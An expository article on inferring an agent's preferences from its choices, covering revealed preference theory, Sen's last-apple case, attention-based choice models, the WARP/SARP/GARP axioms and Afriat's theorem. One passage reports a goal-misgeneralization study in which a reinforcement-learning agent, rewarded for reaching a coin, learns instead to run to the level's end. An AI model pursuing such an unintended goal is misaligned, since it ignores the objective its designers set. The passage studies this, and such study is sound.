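# Inferring an Agent's Preferences from Its Behaviour

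## What choices can tell us about desires

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, a household, an animal or a computer program. Economists have worked on the problem for most of a century, usually with records of purchases. Psychologists and computer scientists have since developed their own methods, which some researchers now use to study language models. The difficulty is much the same in each case: the observer sees an act, but the agent's desires are only one of its causes.

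Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, imagines a flatmate who watches her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although the house has both drinks on both days. Start with the coffee. She had desires, for a taste she likes and perhaps for being awake. She had beliefs, for instance that the jar in front of her held coffee. She picked from the drinks she noticed, which may be fewer than the cupboard held. Habit may have moved her hand before she gave the matter any thought, or she may simply have picked up the wrong jar. And if she hardly cared, chance settled it. Quite different mixtures of these causes end in the same cup of coffee, though they part company once something in the kitchen changes:

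| What lay behind the coffee | What she does when an open tin of tea stands beside the kettle |
|---|---|
| She prefers coffee | Takes coffee again |
| She prefers tea but believed it had run out | Takes tea |
| She prefers tea but never noticed the tin | Takes tea |
| She prefers tea but picked up the wrong jar | Takes tea, most mornings |
| She reaches for the coffee jar out of habit | Probably takes coffee again |
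| She does not mind which | Takes either |

Moving the tin distinguishes a preference for coffee from a false belief about tea, but it doesn't distinguish the preference from a habit. Hiding the coffee jar would be a better test for that, since someone who wants coffee will look for it, while someone with only a habit is more likely to make do with tea. Thoma's flatmate reasons in a similar way about indifference: he knows that she would have chosen as she did on each day even if he had misplaced her drink and put her to some small trouble, so she cannot have been indifferent. An observer can nearly always infer very little from one act, and needs several acts under different conditions, plus some assumptions about what stayed the same between them.

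### Desires, preferences and utilities

A desire is a state that disposes an agent to bring something about. It has an object, such as a cup of coffee, and a strength. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. For example, Thoma likes the taste of coffee better than tea, but she prefers tea on the second morning because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm.

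In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) takes preferences in economics to be total in this sense. They include everything, from moral commitments to whims, that influences a choice apart from the agent's beliefs and the limits on what she can do. A preference is not a judgement about the agent's own good. His example is a woman who prefers that one party win the Senate, though she is rightly convinced that the result will not affect her interests.

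Economists call a preference "revealed" when an observer attributes it to an agent because the agent chose one option while another was available. A stated preference is one that the agent reports in words, when its answer has no other consequences.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. Saying that someone maximises utility means only that she goes as far up her ranking as she thinks she can. The word misleads newcomers because it sounds like the name of a pleasure or a substance that people try to accumulate, which Hausman insists it is not.

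For a finite set of options, such numbers exist whenever the ranking is complete (of any two options, she ranks one above the other or ranks them equal) and transitive (if she ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, she ranks *x* at least as high as *z*). But many sets of numbers will do. Suppose she prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. Here are four utility functions for her:

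| | Coffee | Tea | Water | Coffee–tea gap divided by tea–water gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *v* | 100 | 2 | 1 | 98 |
| *w* | 100 | 99 | 1 | 1/98 |
| *z* | 50 | 40 | 30 | 1 |

If the numbers are ordinal, they represent only her ranking of the drinks, so all four rows mean the same thing. More generally, if *f* is any strictly increasing function, *f*(*u*) ranks the options exactly as *u* does. All four rows predict the same choices, so an observer who only ever sees her pick her favourite drink from a menu cannot tell which row is right.

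Cardinal numbers also represent the relative sizes of the gaps between options. On a cardinal reading, *v* and *w* describe very different people: the first finds tea hardly better than water, and the second finds it hardly worse than coffee. The functions *u* and *z* still agree because *z* = 10*u* + 20, and changing the zero point and the unit doesn't change the ratio of the gaps, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't. An observer can't learn this ratio from simple choices between options and needs other evidence, such as choices among gambles.

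### Samuelson's programme

Economists in the late nineteenth century thought of utility as a quantity of satisfaction. By the 1930s, most economists had given up on measuring it and worked only with rankings. According to Beck (2024) in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, the American economist Paul Samuelson wanted to go further in his 1938 paper, removing preference and utility from economics altogether because he thought nobody could observe them, and rebuilding consumer theory on choices.

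Samuelson worked from prices, budgets and purchases. Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars, bread costs 2 dollars a loaf and apples cost 1 dollar each. She spends all her money on four loaves and two apples. She could have bought two loaves and five apples for 9 dollars, but she didn't. In the vocabulary that Samuelson's approach introduced, she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. Samuelson then required consistency, meaning that she must not buy the second basket on another day when she can also afford the first. Anyone can check this from her receipts and the price list, without asking how she feels about the goods.

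This requirement let Samuelson derive much, though not all, of what the theory of rankings implied about how purchases respond to prices and income. Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with a stronger requirement. His result was awkward, though, because a shopper who meets the stronger requirement buys exactly as if she were maximising some utility function, so the theories with and without utility have the same implications for demand. Whether this was a success depends on Samuelson's aim, which had changed. *Samuelson's Revealed Preference* (Vienneau, 2009) summarises a study by Stanley Wong, who judged the programme a failure. Wong read the 1938 theory as a replacement for utility theory and the next one as an attempt to construct indifference maps (sets of curves, each joining the baskets that a shopper ranks equally) from observed choices. By 1948, then, Samuelson was treating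 purchases as evidence of a shopper's preferences, provided that those preferences were consistent.

Economists kept the same tools when their aim changed. They now routinely fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict choices from menus they have not observed.

### Patterns of choice or states of mind

The programme left open the philosophical question of what economists are describing when they say that a person prefers coffee. Behaviourists think they are describing a pattern in her choices, while mentalists think they are referring to something in her that helps produce those choices. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) defend the mentalist answer and compare preferences to electrons, which physicists take to be real even though they cannot see them directly. Beck notes that an economist can hold the behaviourist thesis about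 the preferences in her models and still sincerely tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, so the thesis is narrower than it may sound.

Amartya Sen raised two objections in a 1973 lecture, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. The first concerns the demand for consistency. Purchases on two different days, considered merely as events, do not contradict each other. We expect a shopper to be consistent because we already assume that a lasting preference lies behind both purchases. The second concerns norms. Police question two suspects separately, and each would get a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both stay silent because their code forbids informing. They act just as they would if each cared about the other's sentence, so an observer who infers their concerns from their silence alone will conclude, perhaps wrongly, that they do. On Hausman's definition, the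 code counts towards the preference, so both men do prefer silence. But Sen's example is still an objection to inferring their desires from their choice.

Hausman himself argues that behaviour reveals people's preferences only to somebody who knows what they believe. In an example he takes from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but falsely believes that it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. False beliefs also make past choices a poor basis for prediction. Beck repeats a case from Thoma in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado cream, which is little reason to expect her to accept another.

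Hausman adds that people have preferences over outcomes they never get to choose. A voter's ballot depends on who she wants to win, but she can't choose the winner herself. An observer who knew only her past votes, and inferred nothing about the policies and personalities she favours, would have little basis for predicting her vote when new candidates stood.

Thoma accepts the point about belief but keeps the choice-based concept of preference. Her paper *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) argues that economists need only a "limited mentalism", in which the agent's beliefs help determine how her options are described, and preference is still choice among the options so described. On this account, Tony never faced a choice between the two restaurants. He chose Bella Napoli over whatever else he thought was open, so his choice doesn't show whether he prefers it to Vesuvio. According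 to Beck, Thoma proposes two rules for describing options. The description must be consistent with what the agent believes, and it must mention any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change her choice.

An observer who ties preference to choice does so because it lets her apply the same decision theory to many kinds of choice, without a theory of what goes on inside the agent. People choose on impulse, by habit, from a sense of obligation and after long deliberation, and researchers have fruitfully applied the same theory to rats and pigeons.

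Thoma draws a further argument from the coffee and tea example. No strict ranking of just "coffee" and "tea" fits both mornings. The flatmate has to rank fuller outcomes, such as tea on a day with an important meeting. To cover other days, he must also include whether the milk is running low, whether the drinker is in a hurry and whether there is a guest she would like to impress. Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to anything so specific. On her account, the drinker is moved by more general desires, such as a liking for a taste or a wish for steady nerves. An observer infers those desires indirectly, by looking for whatever would explain the whole pattern of detailed preferences. If Thoma is right, preferences are an intermediate step for anyone who wants to know what the agent desires.

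Hausman objects that, on Thoma's account, Tony and Vincent can no longer be said to have made the same choice, and an onlooker can no longer see what either of them chose between. He also denies that behaviour gives the economist anything more finely described than a mental preference would be, since all anyone observes is coffee one day and tea the next. Beck objects to the second rule. A feature presumably changes what the agent chooses because she cares about it, so applying the rule still requires information about her motives. Thoma could answer that an observer can discover such features by varying them and watching what happens, with no view about why they matter. That seems right, but only for the features he thinks of varying, and he needs some idea of what the agent cares about to know which ones to try.

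Another objection to defining preference as choice is that "she chose coffee because she preferred it" would then explain nothing. Vredenburgh, in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020), replies that choice-based preferences explain by unifying many separate choices under one pattern, even if they don't identify a cause. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2022), thinks economics can do without the kind of explicit definition of preference Hausman wants.

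Beck's variation on the coffee case shows how behaviourists and mentalists differ over what counts as a successful inference. Suppose that the flatmate has only ever watched her choose on days without a meeting. A utility function that always puts coffee above tea fits everything he has seen, and a behaviourist who wants only to describe her actual choices can be satisfied with it. A mentalist would reject it, because attributing that function to her makes a claim about the mechanism behind her choices, and the claim is false, since the mechanism would lead her to choose tea on the day of a meeting. An inference can therefore fit all the data and still be wrong. Thoma counts hypothetical choices as well as actual ones, so she too would have to reject the function once the flatmate extended it to meeting days. Hausman thinks that this concedes the mentalist's point. He argues that a hypothetical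 choice is a prediction, and that making it requires crediting the agent with a disposition to choose in a certain way if she came to believe certain things, which is what he means by a mental preference.

In practice, mentalists and behaviourists are closer than their slogans suggest, because both need to know the agent's beliefs and both want predictions that hold up on new occasions. They still differ over evidence. A mentalist will use what the agent says about herself, or findings from psychology and neuroscience, to correct a ranking drawn from choices. A strict behaviourist won't, because he thinks the ranking describes nothing beyond the choices themselves. The two sides are closer again on agents other than people. Hausman accepts Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have preferences, understood as dispositions that depend on beliefs, although the underlying causes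 will differ from those in humans.

### The order of the work

The flatmate must first work out what options she thought she had, because every later inference compares the drink she took with the drinks she passed over. Then he can ask whether a single ranking could have produced all her choices. People waver, so he also needs a way to tell chance variation from a real change of ranking. He has to do all this before he can sensibly ask how strongly she prefers one drink to another.

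So far the observer has inferred the agent's preferences among options. To infer her desires, he must also work out what she expected from each drink, which depends on her beliefs. When she pursues an aim through a series of acts that mean little individually, he has to interpret the acts together. He must also decide which of her odd choices reflect her tastes and which are mistakes, and this requires assumptions that the choices themselves do not supply. Finally, he must predict what she will drink on a morning he has not yet seen, and his prediction can fail even if his account fits every morning he has seen.

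## Working out what the agent is choosing between

A choice shows which option an agent took, but not which of its features she wanted. The coffee on the first morning was hot and bitter, it contained caffeine, it came from the nearer jar, and taking it left more tea for her flatmate. Any of these might have been why she chose it. An observer who writes down "she chose coffee over tea" has already guessed which features matter, and he will apply that guess to other mornings, where it may be wrong.

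### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gave an example that has shaped most later discussion. A dinner guest sees a single apple left in the fruit bowl. She would enjoy it, but she leaves it and goes without. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. Write *n* for taking nothing, and *a* and *b* for the apples:

- from {*n*, *a*} she chooses *n*;
- from {*n*, *a*, *b*} she chooses *a*.

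She chooses *n* over *a*, and then chooses *a* when *n* is still available. No ranking of *n*, *a* and *b* can produce both choices. They violate Chernoff's condition, one of the weakest consistency conditions economists use, which says that an agent who chooses *x* and rejects *y* from one menu must not choose *y* from a larger menu that contains everything on the first.

The guest refuses the last apple because she thinks taking it is rude. The apparent contradiction in her choices goes away once the observer lists the options as she sees them, with taking the last apple separate from taking an apple and leaving another. She ranks taking an apple and leaving another above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Sen concluded that an observer cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives,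 values or norms.

A longer menu can also change a choice by giving the agent information. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell a story from Luce and Raiffa about a diner who is offered steak or fish and orders fish. When the waiter adds that the kitchen also has frog's legs and snails, the diner switches to steak, because in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs, and he wants steak only from a good restaurant. His choices have the same form as the guest's, but he can say what he wants (a well-cooked steak) without mentioning the menu, while she can't explain what is wrong with the last apple without saying what else is in the bowl. If a friend assures the diner that the chef is excellent, he should therefore order steak from the short menu, but praise for the apple should not change the guest's choice.

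Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) points out that people may also care how an outcome comes about, including who does the choosing. Suppose a guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but eats it happily when the host puts it on her plate. She objected only to taking the apple herself, not to having it. An observer who records only who gets which fruit will misread her preferences.

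### The price of finer descriptions

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this repair into a general method. For each option *x*, the observer decides which menus are equivalent, writing (*x*, *A*) ~ (*x*, *B*) when choosing *x* from menu *A* is indistinguishable from choosing it from menu *B* in every feature relevant to the agent's criteria. He then replaces *x* with one new option for each group of equivalent menus. In the guest's case, *a* becomes two options and *n* can remain one.

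Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that splitting options in this way never makes consistent choices inconsistent, and can make inconsistent choices consistent. If an observer splits options until each one occurs on only one menu, no two choices can conflict. A utility function that assigns 1 to each option the agent took and 0 to each option she left will then fit any agent. It fits the polite guest, and it would also fit a guest who drew lots. But it can't predict what either would take from the next bowl of fruit, because it hasn't assigned values to those options.

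The observer can't tell from the choices alone where to stop, and the method takes the relation ~ as given. The guest's behaviour at the dinner is consistent with many stopping places. The guest's rule might cover only apples, the last fruit of any kind, or mangoes when older people are at the table, a variant that Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine.

Bossert and Suzumura proposed a different solution: remove from the menu whatever the agent's norms forbid, then test the choices among the remaining options. On this approach, the guest never had the option of taking the last apple. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break their norms. A man who adores mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. If that is right, he weighs politeness against other considerations, and an observer who removes the forbidden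 options from the menu can't detect that trade-off.

### Which differences count

Thoma's rule is that a description of an option should mention any feature whose presence would change the choice. This rule alone doesn't stop options from being split. The guest's choice did change with the menu, so the rule allows the description to include the menu.

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, pressed the problem against philosophers who follow Hume in thinking that reason forbids no preference taken singly and demands only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument from the case of Maurice. Given home or Rome, Maurice stays at home. Given Rome or mountaineering, he goes to Rome. Given mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences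 run in a circle, so they are not transitive. Maurice replies that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative was mountaineering, but not when it was Rome. He has four outcomes in mind, and he ranks them as follows:

home, having declined Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home, having declined mountaineering.

Maurice's preferences are then no longer circular. But if he can always answer this way, transitivity rules out no preferences, and requiring only consistency doesn't constrain what he may prefer.

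Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In a variant he also offered, the observer can distinguish outcomes freely, but the agent must be indifferent between them if the difference doesn't justify a preference. Suppose the guest takes a lone apple from a blue bowl and leaves one in a white bowl. If the colour of a bowl is no reason to want or refuse an apple, she faced the same choice twice and chose inconsistently. But manners are a reason to leave the last apple, so her original choices count as consistent.

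This proposal requires the observer to bring in his own views about what it is reasonable to want. A Humean can't accept that on principle, and it also creates a practical problem for anyone trying to find out what an agent wants. If the guest has a lifelong superstition about white crockery, an observer who decides that bowls don't matter will mistake a steady desire for an inconsistency. The risk of this mistake grows as the agent becomes less like the observer.

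According to Mamou, James Dreier would try to settle the matter by asking whether Maurice ranks staying at home, having declined Rome, above mountaineering. Maurice could never face that choice, but if he has the preference, it shows that his circle comes from something he cares about rather than from carelessness. Mamou answers with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing in her story implies that she has the preference Dreier asks for, yet her choices make sense. Dreier could add further questions to cover her, but then an agent would have to rank a great many pairs of options she could never choose between before anyone could call her consistent. Mamou concludes that decision theory begins only once somebody has supplied a description containing everything the agent cares about, and that a separate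 theory should govern the description. That may well rescue the Humean, but an observer would still have to work out what the agent is choosing between.

An observer who wants to predict choices rather than judge them can use a different restriction. He may split an option by any feature, even a silly one, as long as the feature appears on other menus and the split helps him predict choices there too. "Last of its kind" passes because it helps him predict what the guest will do with pears and slices of cake. "The apple in Tuesday's bowl" fails because Tuesday's bowl won't appear on another menu. The superstition about white crockery passes if she also avoids white plates. This restriction doesn't require the observer to approve of what the agent wants, but it needs more data than Broome's and can't handle a concern that affects only one of her choices.

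### Features that come together

Even a correct list of options does not show what attracted the agent to the one she took. According to Mamou, Philip Pettit holds that people's preferences come from the properties of outcomes rather than from outcomes as a whole. For example, going to the cinema tonight attracts John because he will see a film he wants to see, but it also puts him off because he will disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him.

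Some properties matter to an agent for their own sake, and others only as means. A person may drink coffee because she likes the taste, or because caffeine will keep her awake to finish a report. When the deadline moves to next week, she should lose interest in the coffee if she wanted it only to stay awake, but not if she likes the taste.

Watching her drink ordinary coffee won't tell these apart, because the taste and the caffeine always arrive together. Suppose that the only alternative is herbal tea, with a utility of 0, and that the utility of any other drink is *t* if it tastes of coffee plus *c* if it contains caffeine. Her choice of coffee shows only that *t* + *c* is greater than 0. Here are three of the many pairs of numbers that fit:

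| *t* (taste) | *c* (caffeine) | Ordinary coffee | Decaffeinated coffee | What she takes when offered both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Ordinary |
| 5 | −2 | 3 | 5 | Decaffeinated |

In the last row, she dislikes caffeine but puts up with it for the taste. Watching her choose between the same two drinks for a thousand more mornings would rule out none of the three rows, but offering her decaffeinated coffee would distinguish them.

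*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a well-known experiment with the same difficulty. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a platform game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that it earns more reward, and rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so an agent heading for the coin would have behaved the same way and earned the same reward as one heading for the end of the level.

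The researchers then moved the coin. The agent usually continued to the end of the level, getting past the obstacles as well as before, but often missed the coin. The researchers also trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. These agents missed the coin less often as the share of such levels grew.

Moving the coin ruled out the most natural reading of the agent's earlier behaviour, that it was steering towards the coin wherever the coin was. The agent still jumped and dodged well, so a general loss of skill can't explain the result. It might instead have been steering towards the wall at the end of the level or the right-hand side of the screen, and several reward functions would fit even the new runs. Levels that run from right to left would help to separate the wall from the direction. The test also doesn't show whether the agent registered the moved coin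 and passed it by, or whether a coin away from its usual place had no influence on its moves at all.

### Options the agent never noticed

People may not notice every option available to them. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) models an agent who picks her favourite among the options she notices. An observer who assumes nothing about what she notices can learn nothing about her preferences from her choices, because she may have noticed only the option she took.

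"Revealed Attention" adds the assumption that removing an option the agent had not noticed doesn't change which options she notices. If Γ(*S*) is the set of options she notices on menu *S*, and *x* is not in Γ(*S*), then Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* without *x*). Many ordinary habits satisfy this, such as looking only at the first page of search results or only at the three cheapest suppliers.

Suppose someone takes coffee from a shelf with coffee, tea and cocoa, coffee from coffee and tea, tea from tea and cocoa, and cocoa from coffee and cocoa. Her choices between pairs run in a circle. She may like cocoa best, then coffee, then tea, and overlook the cocoa whenever there is tea on the shelf. Or she may like coffee best, then tea, then cocoa, and overlook the coffee when only cocoa is beside it. These explanations rank cocoa differently, but both put coffee above tea. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that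 any explanation must do so if it assumes that removing a drink she hasn't noticed doesn't change which drinks she notices. When the tea is removed from the full shelf, she switches from coffee to cocoa. Her favourite among the drinks she notices can have changed only if the set of drinks she notices has changed, so she must have noticed the tea. She took coffee when she had also noticed the tea, so she prefers coffee to tea.

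In general, if removing an unchosen option changes the choice, the agent noticed that option and preferred her original choice to it. This rule can show that she prefers one option to another even if she never chooses it when both are available. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a shopper who only ever visits the first aisle of a supermarket. In a version with breakfast cereals, she likes granola best, then muesli, then oats, then bran. The shop keeps bran and oats in the first aisle whenever it has them. Muesli and bran come in big boxes that won't fit in the same aisle, and granola goes in the first aisle only if there is room left. So she never buys muesli while the shop has bran, and she buys bran when those two are the only cereals left. Most observers would conclude that she prefers bran to muesli. With all four in stock, she buys oats. When the bran runs out, muesli moves to the first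 aisle and she buys that. When the oats run out too, she buys granola. By the rule, the first switch shows that she prefers oats to bran, and the second that she prefers muesli to oats, so she prefers muesli to bran.

The rule can mislead when the assumption behind it is false. Taking an unnoticed jar off a crowded shelf may let the shopper see the jar behind it, and her choice may then change although she never saw the jar that was removed. The rule also requires that the options themselves stay the same, and in Sen's example they don't. The guest takes apple *a* when *b* is there and nothing when *b* has gone. Applied mechanically, the rule implies that she prefers *a* to *b*, though she may not even be able to tell the two apples apart. Under the rule, the observer could also explain her behaviour without mentioning manners, by supposing that she likes apples but fails to notice one lying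 on its own, and couldn't tell from her choices at dinner which explanation is right.

Programs that infer people's goals from their actions face this problem too, since they need an account of what each person could have done instead. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) briefly discusses work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who call a wrong account "choice set misspecification". They found that some of these errors do no harm on average, while others lead the program to infer the opposite of the truth. A program would make the second kind of error about Tony, who ate at Bella Napoli because he thought Vesuvio was closed, if it listed both restaurants among his options.

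### Varying one feature at a time

Moving the tin of tea separated some explanations of the coffee, and an observer can test the guest's refusal in the same way. Suppose that she likes apples better than pears, and that he has four explanations of why she left the lone apple:

| Why she left it | One apple among several pears | A lone apple, with nobody watching | A lone apple on a bright plate in front of her, with others present |
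|---|---|---|---|
| She never takes the last fruit | Takes the apple | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| She never takes the last fruit of a kind | Takes a pear | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| She won't be seen taking the last fruit | Takes the apple | Takes it | Leaves it |
| She overlooks single apples | Takes a pear | Leaves it | Takes it |

No single test separates all four explanations. Adding pears only divides them into two pairs, and each of the other tests picks out only one. Together the tests separate all four, provided that each changes only what the observer meant to change, which is harder than it looks. For example, the bright plate is meant to make the apple easy to see, but a guest might take it as an invitation and eat the apple for a reason that isn't in the table.

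*Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025) reports an experiment with induced preferences, in which the experimenter fixes what each attribute of an option is worth to the participants. Participants reacted much more to some attributes than to others because their attention was uneven. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. So if demand shifts after an observer changes or describes an attribute, the shift may reflect attention as well as desire.

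With ten features that are each either present or absent, changing one at a time takes 11 situations, while testing every combination takes 1,024. However, changing one at a time can miss features that matter only together. Suppose the guest leaves an apple only if it is the last one and somebody is watching. If the observer starts with two apples and nobody watching, she takes one. She also takes one if he removes an apple, or if he puts it back and watches her. He would conclude that neither feature matters to her. But if he had started from the dinner table, where she refused the last apple with somebody watching, changing either feature would have changed her choice.

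## Testing whether one ordering can explain the choices

Once the observer has described the options, he can check whether a single ranking could have produced all the choices he has seen. Shopping records suit this test because the price list shows what else the shopper could have bought with the same money.

### From receipts to rankings

Suppose a shopper buys the bundle *x*ᵗ on day *t*, when prices are *p*ᵗ. A bundle lists a quantity of each good, and *p*ᵗ·*y* is what bundle *y* costs at that day's prices. The observer then takes three steps:

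1. For each pair of days, he works out what the bundle from day *s* would have cost on day *t*.
2. If it would have cost no more than she spent, he writes *x*ᵗ R *x*ˢ: her purchase is revealed preferred to the other bundle. If it would have cost strictly less, he also writes *x*ᵗ P *x*ˢ: her purchase is strictly revealed preferred.
3. He follows the Rs from bundle to bundle, looking for a chain that returns to its start and includes at least one P.

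If the other bundle cost the same as hers, she may have been indifferent between the two, so the observer can infer only R. If it cost less, the observer can infer P by assuming that her preferences are locally non-satiated, which means that close to any bundle there is always another she likes better. She could then have afforded something she liked better than the cheaper bundle, and she still chose her own, so she must strictly prefer her own to the cheaper one. Without some such assumption, any set of choices would pass the test, because, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything.

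Here is a record of two days and two goods:

| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, prices (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | (1, 2) |
| Day 2, prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | (2, 1) |

On each day she spends 5 on one bundle when the other costs 4. So (1, 2) and (2, 1) are each strictly revealed preferred to the other. No ranking can put each above the other, so the record fails the test.

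### The three axioms

Economists have three versions of the test. The first two are Samuelson's requirement and Houthakker's stronger one, and *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) traces the third to Hal Varian in 1982:

- The weak axiom (WARP) forbids conflicts between two purchases. In Samuelson's version, two different bundles must never each be revealed preferred to the other.
- The strong axiom (SARP) extends this to cycles of any length, so that *x* R *y*, *y* R *z* and *z* R *x* is forbidden unless all the bundles are the same.
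- The generalised axiom (GARP) forbids only cycles that contain at least one P.

The two-day record violates all three. To see why length matters, suppose a shop sells coffee, tea and cocoa loose, at these prices per 100 grams, and the shopper spends 2 dollars a day:

| | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | 100 g of coffee |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | 100 g of tea |
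| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | 100 g of cocoa |

On Monday she buys coffee over the cheaper tea, but she can't afford 100 grams of cocoa. On Tuesday she buys tea over cocoa but can't afford the coffee, and on Wednesday she buys cocoa over coffee but can't afford the tea. No two days conflict, so she satisfies the weak axiom. But she has put coffee above tea, tea above cocoa and cocoa above coffee, which violates the other two axioms. This can't happen when there are only two goods. Dziewulski and colleagues credit Hugh Rose with showing in 1958 that checking pairs of purchases is enough in that case, if the weak axiom is relaxed to allow ties.

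Ties also distinguish the strong axiom from the generalised one. Suppose apples and pears cost the same, and a shopper buys two apples one day and two pears the next. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, at equal cost. Her choices violate the strong axiom, which applies only to shoppers who always have a single favourite among the bundles they can afford, but they satisfy the generalised axiom because she may like the two bundles equally.

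### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a locally non-satiated utility function will satisfy GARP, since going round a forbidden cycle would make the utility of some bundle greater than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that the converse also holds. For any finite record of purchases, these four statements are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated ranking rationalises the purchases, meaning that each purchase ranks at least as high as everything else she could afford that day.
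2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers *u*ᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one of each for every day, such that *u*ˢ ≤ *u*ᵗ + λᵗ *p*ᵗ·(*x*ˢ − *x*ᵗ) for every pair of days.
4. A continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises the purchases. (Concave means that a blend of two bundles is worth at least the same blend of their utilities.)

The proof builds a utility function out of the numbers in the third statement. Read *u*ᵗ as the utility of the bundle she bought on day *t*, and λᵗ as the utility of an extra dollar that day. The right-hand side is then an estimate of another bundle's utility, made by starting from *u*ᵗ and adjusting for how much more or less the bundle would have cost. Each day gives its own estimate, and the utility function takes the lowest:

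*U*(*x*) = the minimum over all days *t* of *u*ᵗ + λᵗ *p*ᵗ·(*x* − *x*ᵗ).

If she could afford some bundle *y* on day *t*, it cost no more than *x*ᵗ, so that day's estimate of *y* is at most *u*ᵗ. *U*(*y*) is the lowest estimate of *y*, so it is also at most *u*ᵗ. *U*(*x*ᵗ) equals *u*ᵗ because of the inequalities, so no bundle she could afford that day has a higher *U* than the one she bought.

It is harder to show that suitable numbers exist whenever GARP holds. Dziewulski and colleagues work down from the top of the revealed ranking, giving each bundle a utility low enough to satisfy the estimates from the bundles above it. They then make its λ large enough that its own estimates of those better bundles are not too low. A large enough λ always exists because, on the day she chose the lower bundle, the better bundles must have cost more than she spent. Otherwise, her choice would have revealed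 the lower bundle to be at least as good.

Take the earlier shopper, who spent 10 dollars on four loaves at 2 dollars and two apples at 1 dollar, when two loaves and five apples would have cost 9. Suppose that bread rises to 3 dollars the next week, and she buys two loaves and five apples for 11. The old basket would now cost 14, so her second purchase doesn't conflict with her first. Give the first basket *u* = 0 and λ = 1. Its estimate of the second basket is 0 + (9 − 10) = −1, so let *u* = −1 for the second basket. Setting λ = 1 there as well gives an estimate of −1 + (14 − 11) = 2 for the first basket, which is safely above 0. With *b* loaves and *a* apples, the utility function is

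*U*(*b*, *a*) = the smaller of 2*b* + *a* − 10 and 3*b* + *a* − 12.

This function rationalises both purchases. For longer records, a computer can find the numbers quickly, because the inequalities form a linear programming problem.

### How badly a record fails

One slip in a hundred purchases is enough to violate GARP, so researchers also measure how serious a violation is. Afriat's efficiency index, which he introduced in the early 1970s, counts a bundle as passed over only if it was cheaper than the chosen one by some margin. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, *x*ᵗ Rₑ *y* means that *y* cost at most *e* times what she spent on day *t*, and *x*ᵗ Pₑ *y* means that it cost strictly less than that. The index is the largest *e* for which no forbidden cycle remains.

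In the two-day record, she spent 5 each day and the other bundle cost 4. It cost strictly less than 5*e* if *e* is above 0.8, so the cycle remains at 0.81 or 0.9. At *e* = 0.8 the threshold is exactly 4. The other bundle no longer costs strictly less, both Ps disappear, and what is left could be indifference. The index is therefore 0.8. (The record of coffee, tea and cocoa scores only 0.5, because each drink she passed over cost half what she spent.)

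A score of 0.8 means that some increasing utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as any bundle costing up to 80 percent of what she spent, but none does so for a higher percentage. Economists often say such a shopper wastes up to a fifth of her budget. Echenique, Lee and Shum instead measure how much money a trader could take from her. He could buy each bundle on the day it costs 4 dollars and sell it to her for 5 on the day she wants it, earning 2 of the 10 dollars she spends.

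Afriat's index depends on the worst violation, so one large mistake can produce a lower score than many small ones. The Houtman-Maks index is the largest number of the agent's choices that can be kept without a violation, so dropping a nearly consistent choice lowers it as much as dropping a wildly inconsistent one.

### What a pass leaves open

If the choices pass the test, at least one utility function fits them, and usually many do. In the bread example, λ for the second basket could be 1/3 or 50 instead of 1, and the resulting functions rank some unbought baskets differently. The observer can still narrow down how the agent would spend a new budget by ruling out any basket that would create a forbidden cycle with the recorded purchases. Varian developed bounds of this kind in 1982.

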